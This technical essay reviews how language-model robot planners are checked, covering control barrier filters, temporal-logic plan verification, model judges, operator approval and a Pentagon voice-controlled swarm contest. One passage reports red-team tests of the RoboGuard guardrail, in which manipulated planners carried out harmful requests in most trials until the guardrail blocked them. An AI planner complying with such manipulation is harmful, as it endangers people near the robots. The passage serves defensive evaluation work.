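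Drones can collide on the way to well-chosen positions. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six models a tool that computed the positions for a star of ten simulated drones, but the models had to get the drones there. The prompt told them to avoid collisions, but the paper describes no separate filter on the motion. GPT-5.2 did best, succeeding in six of ten runs with three collisions in total, followed by GLM 4.7 with five successes and two collisions. Two smaller, faster models never succeeded, mostly for reasons other than collisions, such as failing to land the drones at the end. The test was deliberately hard, because the tool gave each drone a distant place in the star so that paths would cross. Newer models might do better, but a filter could have dealt with the crossings without relying on the model's judgement.

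SkySim uses a simple filter. Twenty times a second, it gives each drone a velocity towards its goal, with a speed in metres per second equal to the remaining distance in metres. When the distance d between two drones is less than 0.8 metres, it adds a push of 2 × (0.8 − d) to each, away from the other. It then caps the total speed at 0.5 metres per second. Shibu and colleagues saw no physical collisions, even when ten drones each swapped places with the drone opposite.

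However, the formula doesn't rule out collisions. Suppose two drones four metres apart swap places and meet head-on. In the middle, each has two metres to go, so the pull towards its goal is 2. The push away from the other drone can't exceed 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so they keep moving towards each other and collide. If they start only two metres apart, they stop 24 centimetres from each other, where pull and push balance. In practice, a small sideways offset would often let them pass. Shibu and colleagues warn that drones can get stuck in cluttered spaces. SkySim's filter treats the minimum distance as one force among several, whereas SwarmGPT's requires every solution to meet it.

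### What the guarantee depends on

A common form of safety filter does come with a proof. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes it as the main mechanism for correcting a language model's commands before they reach the motors. Designers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter then picks the command u closest to the requested one:

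$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{requested}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

Engineers call h a control barrier function. The condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. (The survey allows a more general function of h on the right, but a constant a is enough here.)

Let h be R1's distance from the boundary around the gate, and let a be 0.5 per second. R1's speed towards the boundary, in metres per second, can then be at most half its distance in metres. If the planner requests 1 metre per second, the filter changes nothing until R1 is two metres away. It allows 0.5 metres per second at one metre and 0.1 at 20 centimetres, so R1 never crosses the boundary.

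The proof assumes that R1 changes speed as soon as the filter sends a command. Suppose R1 is carrying a heavy pallet and can brake at only 0.2 metres per second squared. From 1 metre per second it needs 1² / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5 metres to stop. The filter starts to slow it down two metres from the boundary, so R1 ends up half a metre inside the forbidden zone, even though the software worked as designed. A filter with the right braking limit in its motion model would have started braking earlier.

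Other robots and people can also break the assumptions. *Can I join you?* (2026) studies humanoid robots taking up new positions in a group, and its filter assumes a model of how a robot moves. A robot under outside control may not follow that model, so the paper calls the filter a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. Similarly, if somebody drives R3 by hand, R1's filter can only predict where R3 is going.

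A filter may also fail to find a solution, either because none exists or because time runs out, so designers have to decide in advance what the robots should do in that case. In *Can I join you?*, the system commands the robots it controls to stop. That is reasonable for a robot standing on a floor, but a carrier that stops at a crossing may leave another one too little room to brake, and a drone that hovers may be directly above another. Alternatively, a system can keep a complete safe motion ready at all times, such as one that ends with every robot parked in a free space, and switch to it when the solver fails.

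### When the words set the limit

In all these systems, engineers choose the safety limits before anyone gives a command. "Stay well away from the gate" asks for a new one. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, describe a filter for a single robot that accepts such limits while the robot is working. It has three modules:

- The language module uses GPT-4o to turn the instruction into a JSON record with the type of limit, the object, a buffer distance, and maximum speeds for driving and turning. If the instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the prompt tells the model to ask the user.
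- The perception module finds the object in the camera images. One vision model can look for almost anything by name but draws rough outlines, and another draws accurate outlines without naming what is in them. The module combines the two, uses depth readings to place the object in space, and marks it on a map.
- The safety filter checks the planner's commands against the marked zones, the speed limits and ordinary obstacles.

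For the last step, the filter simulates possible futures. Let l(x) be the robot's smallest safety margin in state x, taken over all the limits, with zero or less meaning a violation. The safety score of the current state is

$$V = \max_{\text{controls}}\; \min_{k}\; l(x_k)$$

The filter tries 50 sequences of controls in each of two rounds and keeps the one whose smallest margin along the way is largest. One version of the filter carries out the planner's command if the predicted margin stays above 0.25, and otherwise switches to the safest sequence it has found. Another version considers 25 standard controls and, among those that don't reduce the score too quickly, chooses the one closest to the planner's command, which gives smoother changes of speed. Both are fast, taking about 2 and 10 milliseconds per decision, respectively.

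Feng and colleagues tested the system in 12 simulated environments, with five runs for each instruction. For comparison, they ran a version that avoided obstacles but had no access to the words. The last column gives the share of runs in which the full system ran out of time before the robot reached its goal:

| Type of instruction | Runs | Obeyed, full system | Obeyed, obstacles only | Full system ran out of time |
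|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area ("avoid the swimming pool") | 20 | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Don't go underneath something | 25 | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| Keep a distance ("0.25 m from cars") | 10 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | 17% | 3% |
| Several at once | 15 | 93% | 33% | 20% |
| Vague ("be extra careful near stairs") | 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The robot broke the instruction in only three of the 110 runs. But a run can count as following the instruction even if the robot stops short of its goal, and with vague instructions the robot ran out of time in four runs out of ten. Sometimes the perception module marked too large an area as forbidden, and sometimes the filter kept overriding the planner although a safe path existed.

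The results also don't isolate the filter's effect, because the route planner received the same forbidden zones and planned around them. The filter may therefore have had little left to correct in many runs. The simulated sensors were also perfect. In a demonstration of one instruction on a real wheeled robot in a cluttered office, the system obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk", while the version without the instruction tried to take a short cut underneath.

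Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, because the filter looks only a short way ahead and samples possible futures at random. They argue that a short horizon is enough because the robot can stop within a few steps. In their simulation, the robot could brake from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second in under 40 centimetres. A loaded carrier would need a longer horizon.

### A misread limit

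The filter depends on the JSON record. In 60 attempts with 12 instructions, GPT-4o wrote a correct record 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight times. This is encouraging, but 12 instructions are too few to show how rarely it would write an incorrect record.

A misreading can be worse than having no limit. Suppose R1 drives down a passage five metres wide, with the north gate on one side and the south gate on the other, and the operator wants it to keep away from people working at the north gate. If the record instead lists the south gate with a buffer of three metres, the filter pushes R1 to within two metres of the people. It raises no alarm because every margin it calculates is positive.

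If the camera doesn't recognise the gate, the map has no forbidden zone and R1 drives without that restriction. If R1's estimate of its own position drifts by half a metre, the three-metre buffer may be only 2.5 metres wide. If the software marks half the passage as "gate", R1 stops and the operator soon notices. Showing the zone on the operator's map before R1 moves would reveal a wrong gate or a missing zone, though not a later drift in position.

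In a robot team, the limit also has to be sent to every robot it applies to, because R1's filter can't enforce it for R3. No filter of this kind checks whether the robots are doing the right task. SwarmGPT's conditions don't include what the show is supposed to look like, and a carrier's filter would keep R1 and R3 apart even if they were taking the wrong pallets to the dock.

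## Checking the plan before any robot moves

If a plan names the wrong pallet, the mistake is easiest to fix before the robots move, when only a line of the plan has to change. Designers therefore check plans before departure. It makes sense to run the checks that need the least computation first, since a plan that names a robot the warehouse doesn't have can be rejected without simulating it.

### The checks in order of cost

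| Check | What it needs | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The permitted actions and fields | Software can read the plan | Any value of the right type |
| Robot ability | A table of abilities | The table allows every assignment | The table itself |
| Resources and battery | Charge levels, reservations, cost estimates | On paper, there is enough for the whole plan | Old readings, poor estimates |
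| Order of actions | Preconditions and dependencies | Each action's listed preconditions hold when it starts | A dependency that nobody listed |
| Site rules | Formal rules and a map | The plan breaks none of the listed rules | A missing rule, a misplaced zone |
| Joint geometry | Every robot's trajectory and size | The predicted paths stay far enough apart | Late starts, objects missing from the map |
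| Simulation | A model of the site, robots and loads | The plan worked in the simulated runs | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Agreement with the command | The operator's words and a judge that can interpret them | The judge found no mismatch | The judge's own reading |

The top-level checks are look-ups and arithmetic, so passing them shows little. Majeed and Majid, for example, acknowledge that their parser does not prove that the robots will be safe once they start moving.

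A resource check has to add up usage across the whole plan. Suppose R1 has 20% charge and the plan gives it two trips to the dock, each using 8%. If the site requires a 5% reserve, either trip would pass on its own, but the two together would leave only 4%.

*SLoSa* (2026), a project on small language models for robot planning, describes a verifier that runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, which determines the result. It tests the safety rules only on plans that a robot could execute from start to finish. This saves work, but the safety score then depends on which plans are counted. If 40 of 100 plans fail an earlier check and 12 of the remaining 60 break a safety rule, the violation rate is 12% of all plans but 20% of those that could have run.

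Geometric checks come late because a plan such as "aisle 2, then the dock" contains no distances. Khatana and colleagues first map each named place to coordinates and use a conventional planner to connect them. Software needs the resulting paths to test whether the robots keep the required separation.

Simulation can reveal problems that no rule covers, such as two carriers that keep giving way to each other. But a plan can pass every simulated run and still be unreliable. One that fails 6% of the time would get through 50 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots and other machines, reports that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real machine.

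### Two site rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic treats a plan as a sequence of steps. At each step, a simple statement such as "R1 is in the gate zone" is either true or false. The logic adds symbols for time, including G for "always" and F for "eventually". The formula a U b means that a stays true until b becomes true, and that b must become true at some point. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of household robots, defines F and G in terms of U. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ", and G φ ("always φ") means that "not φ" never happens.

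The warehouse needs a rule that no robot ever enters the gate zone, and a rule that no drop-off happens before its pickup:

$$G\,\neg(g_1 \lor g_2 \lor g_3 \lor g_4)$$

$$(\neg \text{drop}_p \; U \; \text{pick}_p) \;\lor\; G\,\neg \text{drop}_p \quad \text{for every pallet } p$$

Here g₁ is true while R1 is in the gate zone, and so on for the others. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The second half of the pallet rule covers pallets that stay where they are. Without it, the rule would require the robots to pick up every pallet in the building. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) omits that half. The shorter rule suits assembly work, where the robots have to complete every step anyway.

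Software tests a plan by turning each rule into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. If the rule is that a pallet must be picked up before it is dropped off, each pallet starts in the state "waiting". A pickup moves it to "collected", after which a drop-off is allowed. A drop-off while the pallet is "waiting" leads to "violated", and the software rejects the plan.

Now suppose the operator wants P1 and P2 at the dock, while another pallet, P3, is standing in aisle 3 for a different lorry. The language model confuses P2 with P3 and writes this plan:

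| Step | Action | Robots in the gate zone | State of the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 picks up P1 | None | P1 collected |
| 2 | R3 picks up P3 | None | P3 collected |
| 3 | R1 drops P1 at the dock | None | Drop-off allowed |
| 4 | R3 drops P3 at the dock | None | Drop-off allowed |

The plan satisfies both rules, and P2 never leaves its aisle. (A plan in which no robot moves at all would satisfy them too.)

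A further rule, that P2 must eventually reach the dock, would reject this plan, but whoever writes the rule has to identify P2 correctly. In *As You Wish* (2026), on mission planning for farming, language models produce both the mission plan and the temporal logic for checking it. A separate model agent writes the logic, which should help, but both agents can misread the same sentence in the same way. If both took P2 to be P3, the rule would require P3 at the dock, and the wrong plan would pass formal verification.

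This kind of logic also specifies only the order of events, not how long they last. *RoboSafe* gives the example of a stove that overheats because the robot leaves it on too long after use. A limit in minutes requires a timed logic, which *SENTINEL* leaves out because current household simulators don't model time accurately enough.

### When the order isn't fixed

The table above lists the actions in one order, but R1 and R3 work at the same time and either may be delayed. If each has four actions, those actions can interleave in 70 orders. With three robots and four actions each, there are 34,650 orders.

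Software doesn't have to check every possible order of the robots' actions separately, because it can track how far each robot has got. A robot with four actions has completed between zero and four of them, which makes 25 combinations for two robots and 125 for three. Lim and colleagues search through such combinations for a team of assembly robots, tracking the state of each rule's automaton. The software rejects the plan if any possible order leads to "violated".

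This kind of search could catch the missing dependency that R3 must clear aisle 2 before R1 enters. If nothing in the plan makes R1 wait, the search will reach a combination in which R1 enters while the boxes are still there. That will count as a violation only if somebody has written a rule against it.

When the search finds a violation, the software sends the language model the unsafe plan, the rule it breaks and the sequence of events that breaks it. This feedback is more useful than a plain rejection because it shows which action came too early. The number of attempts is limited, and Lim and colleagues leave open how reliably these attempts produce a safe plan.

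Their method also uses a language model to help turn the factory's written safety requirements into formulas. They assume an expert has confirmed that each formula matches the requirement's meaning, and they concede that these checks are hard to keep up when a factory's rules change often.

### RoboGuard: from general rules to a particular scene

Many safety rules are too general for software to apply directly. "Don't harm anyone" contains no places or actions. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which works out what such rules mean in the robot's current surroundings:

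1. Before deployment, engineers supply general rules and a list of the robot's functions, such as goto(place). The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot works, it builds a map in the form of a graph, which contains places, the passable connections between them, and the objects and people at each place.
3. A language model applies each rule to this graph, reasoning step by step, and writes the result in temporal logic. If the graph shows someone repairing the north gate, the result might be G ¬goto(gate_north). This model never receives the operator's command, so the wording of a command can't talk it out of a rule.
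4. Software joins the formulas with "and", builds an automaton from them and runs the proposed plan through it.
5. If the plan passes, the robot executes it. If it fails, the software corrects it.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the correction as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, but their printed algorithm returns an acceptable plan unchanged and replaces any other plan with the safety formula alone. In the warehouse, that formula would forbid the gate but contain nothing about pallets, so standing still could satisfy it. That is safe, but the operator needs to know that the software has replaced the original plan.

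People can manipulate a language-model planner into producing harmful plans that it would normally refuse, and the researchers used this as their worst case. In 210 simulated trials with the most effective manipulation, the robot carried out the harmful request 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. When the researchers simply asked for the harmful behaviour, RoboGuard lowered the rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. The robot succeeded at every harmless task with and without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, the rate for manipulated requests fell from 100% to 0% over 35 harmful requests, with no loss of performance on ten harmless tasks.

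These are strong results against unsafe plans. The harmless tasks were a weaker test because they involved only finding objects and inspecting safe areas, which gave RoboGuard little to block. Driving a pallet past a gate at a distance of three metres would be a harder test, since an overly strict formula could stop legitimate work. The tests also used only one robot at a time.

The remaining failures came from the formulas. The language model had to infer, for instance, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without the model's step-by-step reasoning, the rate of unsafe behaviour in simulated office buildings rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

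To enforce a keep-out zone, the software has to check every place along a robot's route. The formulas in the paper's simplified example refer to commands of the form goto(region_1), so they cover only destinations. A plan that contains only goto(dock) would satisfy a rule against goto(gate_north), even if the shortest way to the dock runs through the gate zone.

### Six drafts, a verifier and a fixed filter

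Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2026) use a language model for part of the checking in *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*. Their study, from Aston University and two other British universities, concerns two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. Software describes the visible parts and their positions as text. A language model has to use this description and an operator's request to list the parts to remove in a workable order. If a screw holds down the part the operator wants, the model has to list the screw first, even if the request doesn't mention it.

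The full system uses Qwen3-32B to generate six drafts with different random seeds. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks them against written criteria for format, order, duplicates and whether each part is in the scene, then selects the first draft that meets them all. Finally, a fixed filter deletes any part whose name and position don't appear word for word in the scene description.

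The researchers ran each version three times on 600 prompts covering 200 real scenes:

| Version | Whole sequence correct | First part correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, no checks | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.6 s |
| Three drafts and verifier | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.9 s |
| Three drafts, verifier and filter | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.2 s |
| Six drafts and verifier | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.5 s |
| Six drafts, verifier and filter | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.7 s |

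The checks helped, but more than one sequence in six was still wrong, and planning took nearly six times as long. Some errors may have remained because the same model drafted and checked the sequences, so it was likely to repeat some of its misinterpretations when checking.

The filter added 0.8 percentage points with six drafts, or about 14 of 1,800 runs, and took almost no extra time. It can delete an invented part but can't restore a missing one. If the verifier's list includes a screw with a wrong coordinate, the filter deletes the screw and leaves the instruction to lift the part that screw holds down. *Interactive and inspectable LLM planning for human-in-the-loop EV battery disassembly* (Pedretti, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this kind of filter does not ensure that a plan is complete, in the right order or executable.

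Pedretti and colleagues also tested the old six-draft system with a newer model, Kimi K2, and it got 89.6% of the sequences right. They then rewrote the prompts, numbered the parts and replaced the six drafts with one. This version scored 93.5% without checks, 94.7% with a verifier that corrects mistakes, and 95.9% with both the verifier and the filter. The newer model had raised the old system's score by 7.2 points, three times as much as the verifier and filter together added to the new one. Even with both checks, about one sequence in 24 was wrong. Accuracy may be lower on unfamiliar batteries, because the researchers used the same benchmark while choosing the model and prompts.

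### When a proposal becomes binding

A check's result can also become wrong if the situation changes after the check runs. Suppose the dock has one free bay, and R1 and R3 both request it. If software checks each request against the same records, both pass.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, prevent this by separating proposals from commitments. Their system keeps two linked records. One contains the tasks, how they break down into smaller tasks, and the status of each. The other contains the robots' current state, the reservations and any temporary restrictions. Language models, optimisers and simpler programs can all submit proposals, but none of them can change what the team has committed to. A proposal becomes binding only after fixed software has confirmed that:

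- it respects the dependencies between tasks
- the chosen robots have the necessary abilities
- they have enough energy
- the times fit together
- the resources it needs are free and no active restriction forbids it
- it leaves finished and protected work alone

The software then updates both records in a single step and checks later proposals against the updated records. R1 gets the bay, and R3's request fails. If no proposal passes, the team takes on no new work in that round.

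Tang and colleagues tested this in simulated construction missions with 12 robots and about 200 tasks. Over 30 runs, the full system made no invalid commitments. Without the verifier, it made an average of 26.7 per run, though the number varied greatly between runs. The count covers breaches of the kind of rules that the verifier enforces, so the zero is less impressive than it sounds. On a completion score that penalises violations, the system scored 92% with the verifier and 90% without it.

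Verification also took up most of the computing time. At this size, it took about 16 of the 18 seconds the system spent on decisions over a whole mission. With 20 robots and about 330 tasks, it took 150 of 154 seconds.

### Model judges and fixed rules

If the rules don't name the right pallet, none of these fixed checks would reveal that P3 is the wrong one. That requires comparing the plan with the operator's sentence, which a second language model can do. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) cites an analysis that found language models are often better at giving comparative feedback than at producing correct solutions from scratch. This is a reasonable argument for using them as judges, but the paper warns that their reliability is not guaranteed.

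The survey of machine-written robot programs by Li and colleagues reports that the best of 13 systems had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, a test in which models that process images and text judge whether a robot's manipulation task succeeded. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. Judging a finished task from images is different from judging a plan, but the figure can illustrate what such an error rate would mean for a plan checker. If 10 plans in 100 were bad and the checker recognised 77% of the good plans and 77% of the bad ones, it would catch about eight bad plans and let two through. It would also reject about 21 good plans, so most of its alarms would be false, and an operator would soon stop taking them seriously.

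A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and engineers can find and fix the line that caused a mistake. But it covers only what somebody wrote down, and what they wrote can be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot trials in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

A language model can also translate the plan into a formal model for a conventional checker, instead of giving a verdict itself. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) compares these two approaches. The formal route has three outcomes: valid, invalid and unknown. The study leaves the unknown cases out of its accuracy scores and reports them separately. This is fair in a comparison, but a warehouse has to handle those cases too. If a checker returns a verdict on 80 of 100 plans and gets 76 right, it is 95% accurate on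 those 80, but the robots should not move on the 20 plans that have no verdict.

For the warehouse, fixed rules should be able to reject a plan, and a model judge should only be able to raise further objections. If the judge could also overrule a rule, a single misreading could send R1 through the gate zone. A judge limited to objections can still cause delays through false alarms, but it can't make a plan less safe. If the judge keeps raising the same valid objection, engineers can turn it into a fixed rule.

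### Which rules, and which map?

A formal guarantee applies to a model of the warehouse. The software proves that the robots will not break the specified rules if they carry out the plan in the building shown on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues include the same condition in their theorem, which guarantees a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications". *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails for software agents, likewise limits the word "certified" to fixed tests or to a bound on risk under stated assumptions, and explicitly excludes any claim of general safety.

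The proof can therefore be correct while the robots do something dangerous, because the rule may name the wrong gate or the map may be out of date. If staff have moved the barrier at the north gate two metres into the aisle without updating the map, a route that passes one metre outside the mapped zone runs one metre inside the real one. In the battery study, a screw that the camera misses never enters the scene description, so neither the verifier nor the filter will require its removal. Tang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the recorded battery charge is never higher than the true charge, and they state that the guarantee does not cover physical safety.

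Maps also change during a mission. In one of RoboGuard's tests on the real robot, the map contained no people at first, so there was no rule about approaching anyone. RoboGuard added such a rule after the robot found a person. A plan that passed at departure may therefore need another check when the map changes.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage of this process. Translating ordinary language into formal rules introduces errors, the formal model may be inaccurate, and blocking individual unsafe actions can still leave the whole task unsafe. For example, a filter could stop R1 from entering the gate zone but leave it and its pallet blocking an emergency exit.

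Engineers can look for missing rules by deliberately breaking a plan they know is right. If they send R3 through the gate zone, the gate rule should reject the plan. If they put a drop-off before its pickup, the pallet rule should reject it. If they swap P2 for P3 and every check still passes, only the operator can notice the mistake before the robots leave.

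## Deciding what a person must approve

Designers also have to decide when the robots must wait for the operator's approval. They can require it for every action, for the whole plan, or only for cases the software can't settle. They can also let the robots start at once and allow the operator to stop them.

### Four arrangements as the team grows

The table compares the operator's work with three carriers and with twenty robots. The numbers behind it are invented:

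- Under approval of every action, each robot needs an answer once a minute, which takes the operator 10 seconds.
- A plan has four actions per robot, and the operator reads each one in three seconds.
- Each robot runs into two exceptions an hour, which take two minutes each.
- An operator who only watches looks at each robot in turn for two seconds.

| Approval | Work with 3 carriers | Work with 20 robots | Errors a person can realistically catch | Errors likely to get through |
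|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 30 minutes an hour | 200 minutes an hour | A bad next move, such as driving into the gate zone | A wrong goal, a clash between two robots |
| Whole plan | 36 seconds per command | 4 minutes per command | The wrong pallet, gate or number of robots | Badly timed crossings, anything that changes after departure |
| Exceptions only | 12 minutes an hour | 80 minutes an hour | Problems the software reports | Mistakes the software doesn't detect |
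| Right to stop | A look at each robot every 6 seconds | A look at each robot every 40 seconds | Visible errors, such as a leaning load | A wrong goal that looks like normal driving |

Nobody can do 80 minutes of work in an hour, so above a certain team size the robots stand waiting for answers. Researchers call that size the fan-out and estimate it as

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a robot works alone}}{\text{attention it then needs}} + 1$$

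The calculated limit is 50/10 + 1 = 6 robots for a person who approves every action, and 28/2 + 1 = 15 for one who handles exceptions. The real limits are lower because requests bunch together, as when one blocked aisle stops four carriers at once.

An operator who approves each action separately also sees too little at a time. "R3 picks up P3" looks harmless on its own, and only someone who remembers that the command was about P1 and P2 would object. An operator who reads the whole plan sees that line next to the command, but reading doesn't reveal every error. Three carriers form three pairs that could get in each other's way, and twenty robots form 190. No one can check those pairs by reading the plan, so the path finder has to check them for conflicts.

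If the operator only has the right to stop the robots, they never wait for approval, but the operator reacts only after something has begun to go wrong. In a team of twenty, a carrier robot moving at one metre per second travels 40 metres between the operator's checks on it.

For the warehouse, combining these arrangements makes more sense than relying on one. The operator approves the plan before the robots depart, responds to exceptions during the drive and can stop the robots at any time. Separate approval is worth requiring only for a few dangerous actions, such as entering an area where people are working.

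### What the approval screen must show

If the screen only repeats the command and adds an "OK" button, the operator approves the original words and nothing that the software made of them. The screen should show the effective plan, the version that will go to the robots after all corrections. For the pallet command, it could contain the following:

| Part of the screen | Content | Mistake it can reveal |
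|---|---|---|
| Robots | R1 and R3 go. R2 stays because its battery is at 14%. | A poor choice of carrier |
| Pallets | P1 and P2 marked on the map, each with a photo of its label from R4 | P3 in place of P2 |
| Places | Both routes, the dock and the forbidden zone drawn on the map | The wrong gate, or a route too close to people |
| Assumptions | "The gate" is the north gate. "Well away" is three metres, measured from the edge of the load. The rule ends when both robots are parked. | A reading the operator didn't intend |
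| Changes by software | R1 now uses aisle 3 instead of aisle 2. The two drop-off points are further apart. | A correction that defeats the purpose |
| Open points | Nobody has confirmed the map of the north gate since Monday. | An out-of-date barrier |

The assumptions belong at the top of the screen, because no database or solver can confirm them. They should also be few. In a list of forty, most of them trivial, the operator could easily miss the one about the gate. (A system that asks about the gate before it plans has one assumption fewer to show.)

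Approval should apply to one version of the plan. If R1 later waits two seconds for R3, the person doesn't need to approve the plan again. If the software switches to a different pallet, moves the forbidden zone or sends a robot that wasn't on the screen, the earlier approval no longer applies. A fixed rule can detect such changes by comparing the two versions field by field.

### What a person's answer adds

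Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HMCF*, measured a form of approval by exception. In their system, an assistant model assigns the tasks, and a separate model for each robot checks whether that robot can do its share. The operator and all the models share a group chat, where the operator can address one robot by typing @ and its name. The operator can also message a robot privately. This is risky in a team because the other models don't receive those messages, so a private warning to R1 about the gate wouldn't reach R3.

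The simulated tests covered 50 tasks in five settings, including a house and a garden, with ten runs of each task. When a robot's model and the assistant gave conflicting answers about a reassigned task, the question went to a human supervisor, who could answer only once, with "yes" or "no".

| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| Without the supervisor | 88.2% | 17.8 |
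| Without the supervisor or the robots' own checks | 76.6% | 24.2 |

(The paper prints 17.0 steps for the middle version, but its results for the five settings average 17.8.)

The supervisor's answers added 4.2 percentage points, or about 21 of the 500 runs, while the robots' own checks added 11.6 points. Without the supervisor, HMCF did about as well as the best rival system, which scored 88.0% with no human help. Nearly all of HMCF's lead over that system therefore came from the supervisor.

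That person was a robotics expert who knew the simulator, and every answer was correct. An ordinary operator busy with other tasks would give some wrong answers, so the gain in a real warehouse would probably be smaller. The disagreement rule also misses errors that both models make. If both take P3 for P2, nobody asks the supervisor. Li and colleagues plan studies with non-experts. They also tried HMCF on three real robots that searched a laboratory for apples, but only as a demonstration.

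In earlier user studies of language-model interfaces, ten people revised drone shows with SwarmGPT, and participants in the OVITA study rated edits to single trajectories. Neither study measured how many faulty team plans a person would catch, although the value of approval depends on that number.

### Approving without looking

Some of the best-known evidence that people trust robots too much predates these interfaces. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a room, then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it navigate badly. This suggests that seeing a robot fail may not be enough to make people doubt it. But following a robot out of a building is very different from approving a plan on a screen, so we can't use the result to estimate operators'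 error rate. In the BRIDGE study of care robots, some participants made a related mistake, believing that a robot had changed its speed when it hadn't.

Better software can make this problem worse. Suppose an operator approves 40 plans a shift and one plan in 200 is wrong. A bad plan appears about once in five shifts. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 2,000, a bad plan appears about once in fifty shifts, and few people would still be reading carefully after nearly 2,000 good plans in a row.

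A warehouse can measure how often operators catch faulty plans by planting some among the real ones and blocking the planted plans from reaching the robots. If the operator approves 8 of 20 planted plans, the human check catches about 60% of that kind of error. This estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming that operators read every plan they approve.

### A contest for voice-commanded swarms

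On 13 January 2026, the American military opened a contest, with up to 100 million dollars in awards, for software that lets one person command many machines at once. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), this "orchestrator" must turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into actions by a mixed group of vehicles. The contest runs in rounds of growing difficulty, and a company that fails one drops out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a co-sponsor, called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

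Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample commands from the guidance for entrants. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", and another orders vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. Under the guidance, the software must keep working if communications drop out and give operators a realistic picture of whether they can reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control".

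When jamming cuts the radio link, an operator can't stop the vehicles or approve exceptions. Only the approval given before departure remains, so the plan has to specify what the vehicles do when they lose contact.

Google's entry was one of the successful submissions, but the company withdrew. Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google gave notice on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, and officially cited a lack of "resourcing". In a statement reproduced in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, Google said it wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective. The timing suggests the ethics review played a part, but doesn't prove it.

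The contest was supposed to take six months, but ten months after the launch it had no public winner. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) cites a department statement of 19 November 2026 that the results will be made public when the contest ends. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the evaluators used live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload. If the department publishes those measurements, they could fill part of the gap that HMCF left.

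### Can a model translate without controlling?

*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, cites two unnamed people on the role of OpenAI's model. They said it would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. OpenAI said it had not submitted its own bid and that two partners had chosen its open-source model for theirs.

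A diagram in one of those bids shows OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines, and lists its role as "command-and-control" for "Mission Control". The unnamed sources could still be right, because translation software would sit in the same place and another company, Noda AI, was to supply the software that controls the drones. But "command-and-control" normally means more than translation.

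Engineers can enforce part of the separation by running the model once per command, letting it choose only from a fixed list of instructions, and giving it no access to sensors, motors or weapons. The model then can't steer a drone or change the mission in flight.

The translator can decide what the machines will do. "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", a Pentagon example about unmanned boats, leaves the translator little freedom beyond working out which boats belong to the pods. "Unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" leaves far more. Somebody has to define "threat" in terms that the boats' software can test, and that definition determines whether the boats react to an approaching fishing boat. If the translator defines it too broadly, they will react to the fishing boat even if every later program follows its instructions exactly.

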